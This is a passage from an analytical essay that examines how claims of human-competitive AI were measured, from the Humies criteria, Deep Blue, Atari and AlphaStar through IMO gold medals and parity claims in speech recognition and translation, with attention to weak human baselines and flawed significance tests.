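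The figures are compatible with entrants choosing whichever criteria were easiest to argue, but there are more ordinary explanations. Most problems have no competition or expert archive, and only six of the 42 winners were about games. In Kannappan and colleagues' table, 33 of the winners came from academia alone, where people are rewarded for publishing and seldom seek patents. The criteria also overlap. A program that matches a celebrated published result will probably satisfy both B and F, and entrants can usually argue for G as well. Claiming an extra criterion carries no penalty, so entrants may claim several for one strong result.

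Koza's own results support the first of these explanations. *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* (2003) lists 23 results that involve patents, nearly two thirds of the total. Many of them are electrical circuits, a field with a long history of patents. The criteria a result meets seem to depend heavily on its field.

The data also cover only the 42 winners, so the pattern may reflect what the judges liked rather than what entrants preferred to claim. Comparing the letters on the losing entries could settle the matter. Kannappan and colleagues do not state whether they took the letters from the entry forms or assigned them themselves. The antenna has three letters in their table, the same number as on its form, which suggests that they used the forms. They disclose that two of them, Sipper and Lee Spector, had won eight of the prizes between them, and that Spector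 had served as a judge.

A claim that depends on argument may still be a good one. Kannappan and colleagues' slides, *Analyzing a decade of Human-competitive (“HUMIE”) winners*, give the example of a 2009 winner that met only criterion G, a method for repairing faulty software automatically. Few programmers would dispute that such repair is difficult.

### Old patents and missing failures

A result can fail seven of the eight criteria and still count as human-competitive, because meeting one is enough. The entrant also chooses which criteria to claim. This is the "at least one of" problem again, except that the judges can refuse a claim they find unconvincing.

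The criteria apply to individual results, and researchers submit only their successes. If a research group tries genetic programming on twenty problems and gets one patentable circuit, the circuit counts as human-competitive and the other nineteen attempts are not recorded. Koza's count of such results rose from 36 in 2003 to 76 in 2010, but neither figure comes with the number of attempts. Dividing the 36 results by the 3,440 genetic programming papers in a bibliography mentioned on his 2003 web page would not give a valid success rate (it comes to about 1%), since many of those papers never tried to match human work and several of the 36 results come from the same book. Without a success rate, it is hard to judge Koza's claim that the method delivers routinely.

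A paper can report failures and still win. *A systematic study of automated program repair*, another paper on software repair, won bronze in 2012. According to its subtitle, the method fixed 55 out of 105 bugs at $8 each, so readers can see immediately that it left 50 unrepaired.

The original list gives a surprising amount of credit for matching past work. Of the 23 patent-related results in Koza's 2003 list, 21 reproduce inventions that were already patented, and only two are new. One of the 21 is the rediscovery of a filter circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917. It meets criterion A because Campbell had a patent and criterion F because his filter was an achievement at the time.

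There is a case for counting such rediscoveries. Campbell's filter is not a toy problem, and a patent office had accepted it as an invention long before genetic programming existed, so no one could have tailored the standard to suit the program. Koza adds in his 2010 paper that most of the results that duplicated a patent's function did so in a new way, without infringing the patent.

But the comparison favors the program. A researcher who sets out to rediscover a filter knows that a solution exists, roughly which components it needs, and how to score a candidate. Campbell had to find out that such a filter was possible, and he had no computer to try out thousands of circuits. Matching his result shows that the program can find a design of that difficulty once somebody has set up the search, but it is much weaker evidence that the program could do the work of an inventor today.

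Criterion H was similarly lenient, since a program only had to hold its own. Koza's list includes a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs in the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer tournament. That result is fairly called competitive, but the program lost to many of its rivals.

### The 2026 revision

For the 2026 awards, the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four. Meeting one is still enough. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page includes both lists.

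| Since 2026, the result must | Closest old criteria | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify today as a patentable new invention | A | Reproducing an old patent no longer counts |
| Appear in a peer-reviewed scientific journal as new science, regardless of its evolutionary origin | D | "Publishable" has become "published", and in a journal |
| Beat the latest human solution to a long-standing or previously unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty | E and G | A tie no longer counts, and difficulty alone is not enough |
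| Win a regulated competition involving human contestants | H | Holding one's own no longer counts |

Criteria B, C and F, which accepted a match with an old journal article, an archived result or a past achievement, are gone. In the other criteria, "equal to or better than" is now "better", and "holds its own or wins" is now "wins".

The call gives no reason for the changes. Judging by the wording, they seem to respond to the weaknesses described above, especially the credit for rediscoveries. The deleted archive criterion was one of the few that relied on an independent panel, so the changes are not simply a move towards outside verdicts. All three deleted criteria accepted results no better than something people had already done. After two decades of awards, the organisers may have felt that matching earlier work was no longer much of an achievement.

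Several old successes would fail under the new rules. Campbell's filter is not a new invention, and the soccer program did not win. The antenna team would have had to make a different case, since its form cited a workshop and a symposium rather than a journal, and described the antenna's performance as "comparable" to the contractor's. The team could have used the later efficiency measurements to argue that its antenna was better, but it would still have had to show that the problem was long-standing or previously unsolved.

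The new rules add a requirement that authors describe their methods in enough detail "to make it credible that it can be independently reproduced". Nobody has to reproduce the result before the judges meet, and authors do not have to publish their code. The requirement should weed out results that depend on an undisclosed trick, but authors still do not have to say how many runs failed.

Another addition covers results that seem to owe most of their human-competitive character to non-evolutionary deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The judges will evaluate these results on their use of, or contribution to, evolutionary computation. The call does not explain this rule either, but recent entries suggest a reason. The silver winner in 2025 and a finalist in 2024 both combined evolution with a large language model. In such systems, the language model typically proposes changes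 to a program, and the evolutionary part decides which versions to keep and develop further. When the result is impressive, it is hard to tell which part deserves the credit.

The clause is a rule about credit, so a program could outdo every human expert and still fare badly with the judges if the language model was mostly responsible for the result. That is reasonable for a prize meant to promote evolutionary computation, but it makes the list of winners a poorer guide to what machines can do. It is also in some tension with Koza's original principle that a result should be judged on its own merit, whatever produced it.

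Entries fell from 16 in 2024 and 15 in 2025 to nine in 2026, the first year of the new criteria. The stricter rules may have discouraged entrants, but numbers this small vary from year to year anyway. The judges gave prizes to four of the nine, and gold went to a method for discovering efficient ways to compute mathematical functions.

The criteria are still loose in some ways. Entrants choose which criterion to claim, and they can say a result "would qualify" for a patent without applying for one. The third criterion is also oddly worded, because a previously unsolved problem may have no human solution to beat. The call requires a "clear and convincing argument" from anyone who relies on that criterion alone, which again leaves the decision to the judges. Other people set the task and determine the winner only in a competition, and even then the entrant chooses which competition to enter.

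## Contests against people in games and mathematics

A contest gives the entrant less say in how it is tested, because somebody else sets the task, the human opponents want to win, and the outcome is a score rather than an argument. That may be why the Humies kept competitions on their list in 2026, although an entrant now has to win rather than hold its own. But the two sides still have to agree on the conditions, such as how fast the machine may act or who marks its answers, and most of the arguments over famous contests have been about those conditions.

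### Deep Blue and the Fredkin Prize

In chess, the criterion was set long before a machine met it. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin endowed a prize at Carnegie Mellon University with three levels: $5,000 for the first program to play at master level, $10,000 for the first at international master level, and $100,000 for the first to beat the reigning world champion. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, won the $5,000 prize in 1983. Deep Thought, built by a group of Carnegie Mellon graduate students, won the $10,000 prize in 1989. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, one of the students, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had set out to win the Fredkin Prize. He moved to IBM, where Deep Thought's successor became Deep Blue.

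Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in two fast games in 1989 (Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). In February 1996 he played Deep Blue in Philadelphia over six games under tournament conditions. The machine's win in the first game was historic but did not earn the prize, and Kasparov took the match 4–2. They played again in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last to take the match 3½–2½. Hsu and his IBM colleagues Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane collected the $100,000 prize that summer.

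Even a definition as plain as "beat the world champion" needed some interpretation. Kasparov had broken with the international chess federation in 1993, and its champion in 1997 was Anatoly Karpov. The ambiguity caused no trouble because hardly anyone doubted that Kasparov was the stronger player.

The rules of the 1997 match let IBM's team change the program between games, and the team said it did so to repair weaknesses that the games had exposed. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, describes the format as "machine and humans, versus a human". Human champions also work with assistants between games, so the rule was less one-sided than this description suggests, but the final score does not measure one fixed program. Kasparov was also at a disadvantage in preparation, because IBM could study his whole career and he had no games by the 1997 machine to study.

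The most bitter dispute was over the second game. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move in a position that he could possibly have drawn, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He then suggested that a human player had intervened during the game. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* reports that IBM denied this and refused his request for printouts of the machine's log files, though it later published the logs on the internet. IBM also declined his demand for a rematch and dismantled the machine. Nobody has produced evidence of cheating. Still, IBM hosted the match, owned one contestant and held the only records that could have been used to check the accusation at the time. It could easily have agreed to give the logs to a neutral arbiter after each game.

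### What beating one champion settles

The match settled the Fredkin question of whether a program could beat the best human player under serious conditions. A champion is a convenient baseline because critics cannot object that the program should have faced a stronger player.

It is less clear whether Deep Blue was the stronger player, because six games are very few. If the two were equal and drew about half their games, the machine would win a six-game match 39% of the time. If it were weaker, averaging 0.4 points a game, it would win about 16% of the time. Kasparov led 6½ to 5½ over the two matches, though IBM improved the machine between them. If he had played on in the second game of the later match and drawn it, with the other results unchanged, that match would have ended 3–3 and the $100,000 would not have been paid.

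A rematch would have helped settle this question, but the answer came from other programs over the following decade. In 2006 Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and by then few people were surprised.

The match also left open whether a computer could rival the human brain, although people had long considered chess an ideal test of this, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The computer evaluated 200 million positions a second, which no person does, and could only play chess. It played at a champion's level without most of the abilities that observers had assumed a chess champion must have.

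### Atari games and the human-normalised score

One way to avoid rewarding such a narrow machine is to test the same method on many games. Researchers did this with the games of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, and ran into the problem of adding up the results. A point in one game is worth nothing like a point in another. They therefore convert each result into a human-normalised score:

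(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the score of a human reference player. A result of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human reference.

The human scores used for comparison came from very few people. For a 2015 paper in Nature, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours. It then averaged the tester's scores over roughly 20 attempts of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the program, with the sound off, and could not pause or reload. DeepMind called the program's play comparable to a human's, or better, wherever it reached 75% of the tester's score, which it did in 29 of 49 games. Both sides had the same picture and time limit, but the program had the equivalent of about 38 days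 of practice at each game, compared with the tester's two hours.

How researchers combine scores across games matters as much as who played the games. Suppose an agent gets normalised scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 40 on five games. The mean is 8.36, so its makers could announce that it plays more than eight times as well as a person, although it loses to the person in four of the five games. The median, 0.5, better reflects its performance on a typical game, but it would still be 0.5 if the agent had scored zero on its two worst games. Scores like 40 do occur, mostly where a machine's reflexes can keep a game going indefinitely or where the human reference player barely beat random play, which makes the denominator of the normalised score tiny.

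Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with human world records and re-evaluated Rainbow, then a leading agent, under fixed training and test conditions. They concluded that earlier claims of expert or superhuman play might not be accurate. An invented game shows how much the choice of reference player can matter. If random play earns 100 points, a tester with two hours of practice 1,100, the record holder 50,100 and the agent 2,100, the agent's margin over random play is twice the tester's but only 4% of the record holder's.

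World records are a harsh standard for "human-level", though, because a record is the best of a huge number of attempts by devoted players, while an agent's score is usually an average over its attempts. But they are the right standard for "superhuman", which was the word in dispute. Toromanoff and colleagues also found that small changes in the conditions, such as the maximum playing time, could greatly change an agent's results. Time limits affect human scores too, because a five-minute limit hides most of the difference between a competent player and one who can survive for hours.

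Later work adopted the records as a reference. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists capped record-normalised scores for a range of agents on 57 games. A cap limits how much one game can raise the mean. With a cap of 2, the mean of the five scores above would fall from 8.36 to 0.76. Another remedy is to require success on every game. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human reference on all 57, but that reference was still a modest one.

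### AlphaStar's speed and view

In a real-time game, a machine can win by acting faster rather than planning better. This was the objection to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and direct armies of dozens of units or more. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. All ten games used one map and one of the game's three races, Protoss. MaNa specialised in Protoss, but TLO normally played a different race.

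DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that the average was the wrong statistic, because professionals inflate their count with clicks that do nothing, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had an effect. In the decisive fights its rate also rose far above its average, at times past 1,000 actions a minute, with a precision no human could match. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions, but the cap allowed it to use most of them in a single second.

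AlphaStar also saw more of the map than a human player, who looks at one part at a time and has to move the camera to see another. The version that won the ten games saw everything visible to its side across the whole map at once. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. That loss is weak evidence that the wide view had made the difference, though many viewers took it as proof. It was one game, and the camera version had trained for only about half as long.

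DeepMind changed the conditions for its next test, which it reported in Nature that October. AlphaStar now used a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, a limit that TLO had reviewed. It played all three races, with a separately trained network for each, on the maps then in official use. Its opponents were players on the game's European online ladder who had agreed that they might face it but did not know when they had. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

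The ladder test was a much better experiment than the January games, and it answered a different question. The January games compared AlphaStar with two named professionals, as the Deep Blue match compared Deep Blue with Kasparov, while the ladder placed it within a large population. Being better than 99.8% of active players is a strong result, but the game has many thousands of them, so plenty of people might still be better. Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not treat it differently from a person, which made the ratings fair, but they also could not study it for weaknesses, as professionals do before an important match.

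### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students under 20. They get six problems over two days, in 4.5-hour sessions, and write a full proof for each. Each proof earns up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point short of gold. However, experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days.

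In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35, exactly the minimum for a gold medal that year.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement with the IMO | None | Submitted its answers for official grading |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and help | No tools or internet | Worked in ordinary language; had a collection of good solutions and general hints on IMO problems |
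| Announced | 19 July | 21 July |

Details of OpenAI's attempt come from an interview in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and details of Google's come from Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered.

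OpenAI got most of the first headlines by announcing its score two days before Google DeepMind, though no one at the IMO had checked that score. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that his company had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to receive recognition first. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his team had spoken to a board member before publishing.

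Google's claim to official grading was also doubted. One of the coordinators, who settle each student's marks, wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot. The usual procedure involves a confidential marking scheme, the team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and says an arbiter outside the companies should set and publish the test conditions. However, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points, and both companies posted their proofs, so any mathematician could check them. I see little reason to doubt that the proofs were right.

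The IMO did not check how the systems produced their solutions. Google said in its announcement that the review did not cover its system or processes, and Dolinar said the organisation could not validate how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

Computing power matters because it can allow extra attempts. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl explains that models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to several students working separately and then handing in the best of their answers. Contestants given the same 4.5 hours can therefore do very different amounts of work.

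Results also depend on how much effort goes into drawing out a model's ability. Riehl cites a parallel test by the website MathArena in which five publicly available models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to produce a single completely correct solution. Yet Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) recall in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that Huang and Yang soon reached gold level with models of that generation by having them check and revise their own proofs. Huang and Yang's prompts reportedly included some help, such as a suggestion to use induction on the first problem. Even so, the failure on MathArena reflected the test procedure as much as the models.

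The medal is a coarse measure. Of 630 students, 26 scored higher than the two systems, including five with full marks. Both systems missed the sixth problem, which demanded the most creativity. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates its difficulty at 50, compared with 15 for the fourth and fifth problems. The systems still reached the gold threshold because five solved problems happened to be enough in 2025.

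### Full marks in 2026

A year later, the best systems could solve the sixth problem too. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia as well. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

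The conditions were also clearer than in 2025. According to RedNote, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, could not intervene during the test, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. These rules address many of the coordinators' complaints but still do not limit computing power.

Moshkov and colleagues published the models and code behind Nvidia's official entry, along with an account of the resources it used. In the first round, three versions of one model wrote 384 attempted proofs of each problem. Two of the versions then each judged every attempt eight times. If no proof passed every judgment, the system revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds. The run used about 4,800 hours of graphics processor time. All the submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes of the start of their session,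 so the 4.5-hour limit, which puts students under heavy pressure, hardly constrained the system.

The entry scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold. Nvidia's AI graders had estimated about 32, and a separate panel of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards also arrived at about that score. Both gave more credit for the proofs on problems 3 and 6 than the official graders, who awarded one point for each. A two-point error could easily have turned a silver medal into a gold one, and the second set of AI graders did not catch it.

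Unofficial scores therefore deserve a little more caution than official ones, though there are now many of them and they broadly agree. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more systematic trial of five models. Each answer was audited by a different AI model from the one that wrote it, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Only a complete argument could earn seven points, and one that left an essential step unproved got none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its maker's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 32.0 in AutoFyn's, with no change to the model. Only the higher score would have won gold on the official scale.

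The Olympiad is saturated for the leading systems, which all score the maximum of 42, so it can no longer rank them. It still distinguishes weaker systems. In the AutoFyn trial, models below the frontier failed to solve problem 3 in all 18 runs, across two agent harnesses.

With full marks, these systems match the world's best school students on problems that have known solutions and take a talented teenager about an hour and a half each. The score doesn't compare them with professional mathematicians. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as a student but found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

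## Human parity in speech recognition and translation

Speech transcription and translation have no equivalent of an Olympiad, where outsiders set and mark the exam, so researchers who want to compare a machine with professionals must hire the professionals and decide how they will work. Microsoft researchers did this and announced "human parity" for transcribing telephone calls in 2016 and for translating Chinese news in 2018. They used well-known test sets and followed the accepted procedures of their fields, but most of the problems with these claims came from those procedures.

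### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "I left the car at the station" and the transcript reads "I left a car at station", one of the seven words is wrong and another is missing, so the error rate is 29%.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on recordings from a test that NIST, the US standards institute, ran in 2000. In the Switchboard part of the test, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while in the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's word error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for the transcribers. Switchboard has about 21,000 words,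 so the system's lead there was about 20 words.

The team deserves credit for measuring human performance at all. Earlier papers had usually quoted a human error rate of about 4% from a 1997 survey by Richard Lippmann, and the machine still made more errors than that. The team included the recordings in the work Microsoft regularly sent to a commercial transcription service. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it, and neither knew it was a test.

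IBM researchers then repeated the human measurement more carefully in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They hired three transcribers with good records on earlier projects, had each transcribe the calls independently, and had a fourth, senior transcriber check the results. They used the best of the three results as their human figure.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
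|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Picking the best of three transcribers makes human performance look a little better, but it accounts for only part of the change. After checking, even the weakest of IBM's three transcribers had error rates of 5.6% on Switchboard and 7.8% on CallHome, both lower than those of Microsoft's transcribers. Selecting good transcribers and checking their work cut the human error rate on CallHome by about a third or more.

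Both human figures are legitimate, but they support different claims. Microsoft's figure measures the accuracy a customer could expect from an ordinary commercial service, which is useful to a company deciding whether to replace that service. IBM's shows roughly how accurately skilled people can transcribe when they take care. "Human parity" suggests the second standard to most readers, and neither company had reached it.

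In August 2017 Microsoft announced that a new system had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome the best systems were still well above 6.8%. The difference may arise because most of the speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the recordings used to train the systems. Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft examined this overlap in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). They also found that people and machines mostly got the same short words wrong. The exception was that the machine tended to confuse "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which encourages the other speaker to go on. A person following the conversation rarely confuses the two, but the error rate counts each such mistake as only one wrong word.

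The best-known human error rate in image recognition came from one person. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and in its annual contest a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 more, and got 5.1% wrong. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% and said it had surpassed human-level performance. With 1,500 pictures, Karpathy's score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, several times the gap between the two scores. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 pictures, got 12.0% of 258 wrong. If the organisers had published only that score, the contest's 2013 winner, at 11.7%, would already have counted as superhuman. Much of the difficulty for people was learning the categories, which include more than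 a hundred breeds of dog.

### Parity as a failed significance test

Speech has more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence has many good translations, so researchers ask people to rate translations. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) gave a general definition of parity, which is that a bilingual judge considers the human and machine translations equally good. To make this testable, they added a statistical definition, under which a system has achieved parity if its quality scores on a test set show "no statistically significant difference" from those of the human translations.

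Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of single Chinese sentences from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the original meaning. Microsoft's best system and the professional translators scored less than a point apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The system also scored significantly higher than non-professional translators recruited online.

The statistical definition wrongly presumes parity until a study shows a difference, so a machine can meet it just because the study was too small or too crude to show one. Jones and Bergen's pass mark for the Turing test has the same flaw. Suppose people are really 3 points better than the machine on the 100-point scale, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. A study with 100 ratings for each side would miss that difference, and so count as showing parity, about 86% of the time. With 2,000 ratings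 for each side, it would do so only about 3% of the time. Under this definition, a company therefore has a better chance of reaching human level if it spends less on its evaluation.

The usual remedy is an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say one point, and claim parity only if the whole margin of error lies within it. Hassan and colleagues had collected many ratings, however, so the size of their study was not its main weakness. More ratings of the same kind would not reveal any mistakes the raters could not see.

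### Whole documents, original texts and expert raters

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations and say which they preferred. Some saw single sentences and others whole articles. Some judged adequacy (whether the meaning was right) with the Chinese in front of them, and others judged the fluency of the English alone. Each row of the table summarises about 200 judgments.

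| Judged on | Shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy | Documents | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Documents | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The first row comes closest to Microsoft's procedure. The machine's small lead was not significant, so by the statistical definition it had reached parity. In the other three rows, the translators significantly preferred the human version. Some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, the system used different names for the same feature of the messaging app WeChat, at one point calling it "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one of those sentences may find it acceptable, but someone reading the whole article won't know whether the names refer to the same feature. Lack of context was only part of the problem, because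 Microsoft had asked only about adequacy, and the third row shows that the translators found the human English more fluent even when they judged one sentence at a time.

Antonio Toral and colleagues looked at the source text instead. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), they point out that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had started out as English news, which somebody had translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than original writing, and the machine was in effect turning it back into English. The researchers had people rank three translations of each sentence, by a professional, by Microsoft's system and by Google's, and converted 6,675 pairwise comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, a method devised for ranking video game players. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's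 system 1.20, a significant difference. On text that had started out as English, the scores were 1.06 and 0.77, and the difference was not significant. (That second result doesn't prove parity on translated text either, for the reason given above.)

They also compared professional translators with non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with each other more often and separated the human translations from the machine's more clearly. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), a study of German–English translation, confirmed earlier findings that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from the reference wording, as good translators often do on purpose, and to favour literal machine ones. Although this evidence comes from other languages, it suggests why crowd workers might miss the difference.

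Members of both groups combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They advise evaluators to:

- use professional translators as raters
- show them documents rather than sentences
- ask about fluency as well as adequacy
- avoid heavily editing the human translations for fluency, since this can make them less accurate
- use only texts originally written in the source language.

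The paper describes Microsoft's evaluation design as what the field then considered best practice. Nobody chose the sentences or raters after seeing the results, so this was not cherry-picking. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, had developed its procedures to rank systems that were all much worse than people, and having inexpert raters judge single sentences was good enough for that. As the systems improved, a growing share of their remaining mistakes were of kinds that these procedures could not detect. The weaknesses in human baselines that Wei and colleagues later found across AI evaluations can also arise without any intent to mislead.

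Microsoft also deserves credit for publishing its translations and ratings, which let critics test the system behind the announcement within months. Kasparov could not do this with Deep Blue.

### Professionals and machines at WMT in 2025

WMT adopted much of the advice. From 2019 it used texts originally written in the source language and began to show raters more context, and it later moved to professional raters. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which systems translated whole documents. The organisers used a program to select texts that were likely to be hard for machines to translate. For most language pairs, professional translators marked each error as minor or major and gave each passage, usually a paragraph, a score from 0 to 100.

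These stricter conditions restored the human lead in only some languages. Fifteen of the 16 language pairs included a professional translation, which reached the top group in six. In the other nine, at least one machine did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the professional, or not significantly below, in ten of the 15.

| Translation | Human score | Best machine's score | Number of raters |
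|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 40 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 39 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4 |

The official ranking counts the bottom row as a machine win, but it is hardly evidence of human-level Maasai translation. Either both translations were terrible or something went wrong with the rating, and the four raters' scores on a shared set of passages barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17). The Czech–German and English–Czech results each depend on one rater's judgment, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The ImageNet figure also depended on one person, though that person did the task rather than judging it.

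The human entry also represents only one standard of human translation. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals prepare these translations but do not necessarily check them as thoroughly as they would a published novel or a sworn legal translation. In Russian, nine systems ranked above the human version, but knowing how much of that gap was due to the quality of that one translation would require a second, independently commissioned one. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters' stylistic preferences may also have contributed. Still, machines won in too many languages, including ones as different as Chinese, Serbian and Ukrainian, for a few poor human translations to explain the results. By 2025, the best systems in many major languages could match or beat the kind of professional translation that WMT commissions, but human translators were clearly ahead in Icelandic and Estonian.

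Human raters were also needed to catch a system that had been trained to score well on automatic metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had used two automatic scoring methods as a training signal, one of them from the same family as a metric in the ranking. When people judged its translations into Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 points out of 100. The system was strong in many other languages, but its results in the automatic ranking were largely an example of Goodhart's law.

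### A shrinking human baseline in 2026

WMT (2026) changed the human side of the comparison for that year's contest. It encouraged translators to start from a machine translation and correct it, as many professionals now do, and planned to have no human translation at all for many language pairs. A corrected machine translation is a sensible standard for quality, but a system that falls short of it has done worse than a person assisted by a machine, and a system that matches it may partly be matching other machine output.

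*In the Blind*, by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), who had entered the contest themselves, recomputed the scores from the ratings WMT released. Across 16 language pairs and 44 systems, translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first. Corrected machine translations ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. Spoken material caused much of this difference, because each spoken document was a single passage, whereas a software document could contain dozens.

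The two years are hard to compare, so first place for people may not be a reversal of 2025. Human entries appeared in only six of the 16 language pairs. Four of those six were also in the 2025 evaluation, and people had already led in three of them (Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese). The systems were also rated on different selections of text, so the overall ranking mixes easier and harder material. The result does show that good human translation was still a serious standard in at least some languages.

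The same data show how a system can reach parity because a significance test fails to find a difference. Kanojia and colleagues built their entry by choosing among the outputs of several AI models. With spoken material excluded, it scored 2.2 points below the corrected machine translations when they compared 1,161 passages, and the margin of error excluded zero. When they first averaged the scores within each of 178 documents, the gap was 1.0 point and the margin ran from 4.1 points behind to 1.9 ahead. Under Microsoft's 2018 definition, the entry would have reached parity by the second calculation but not the first.

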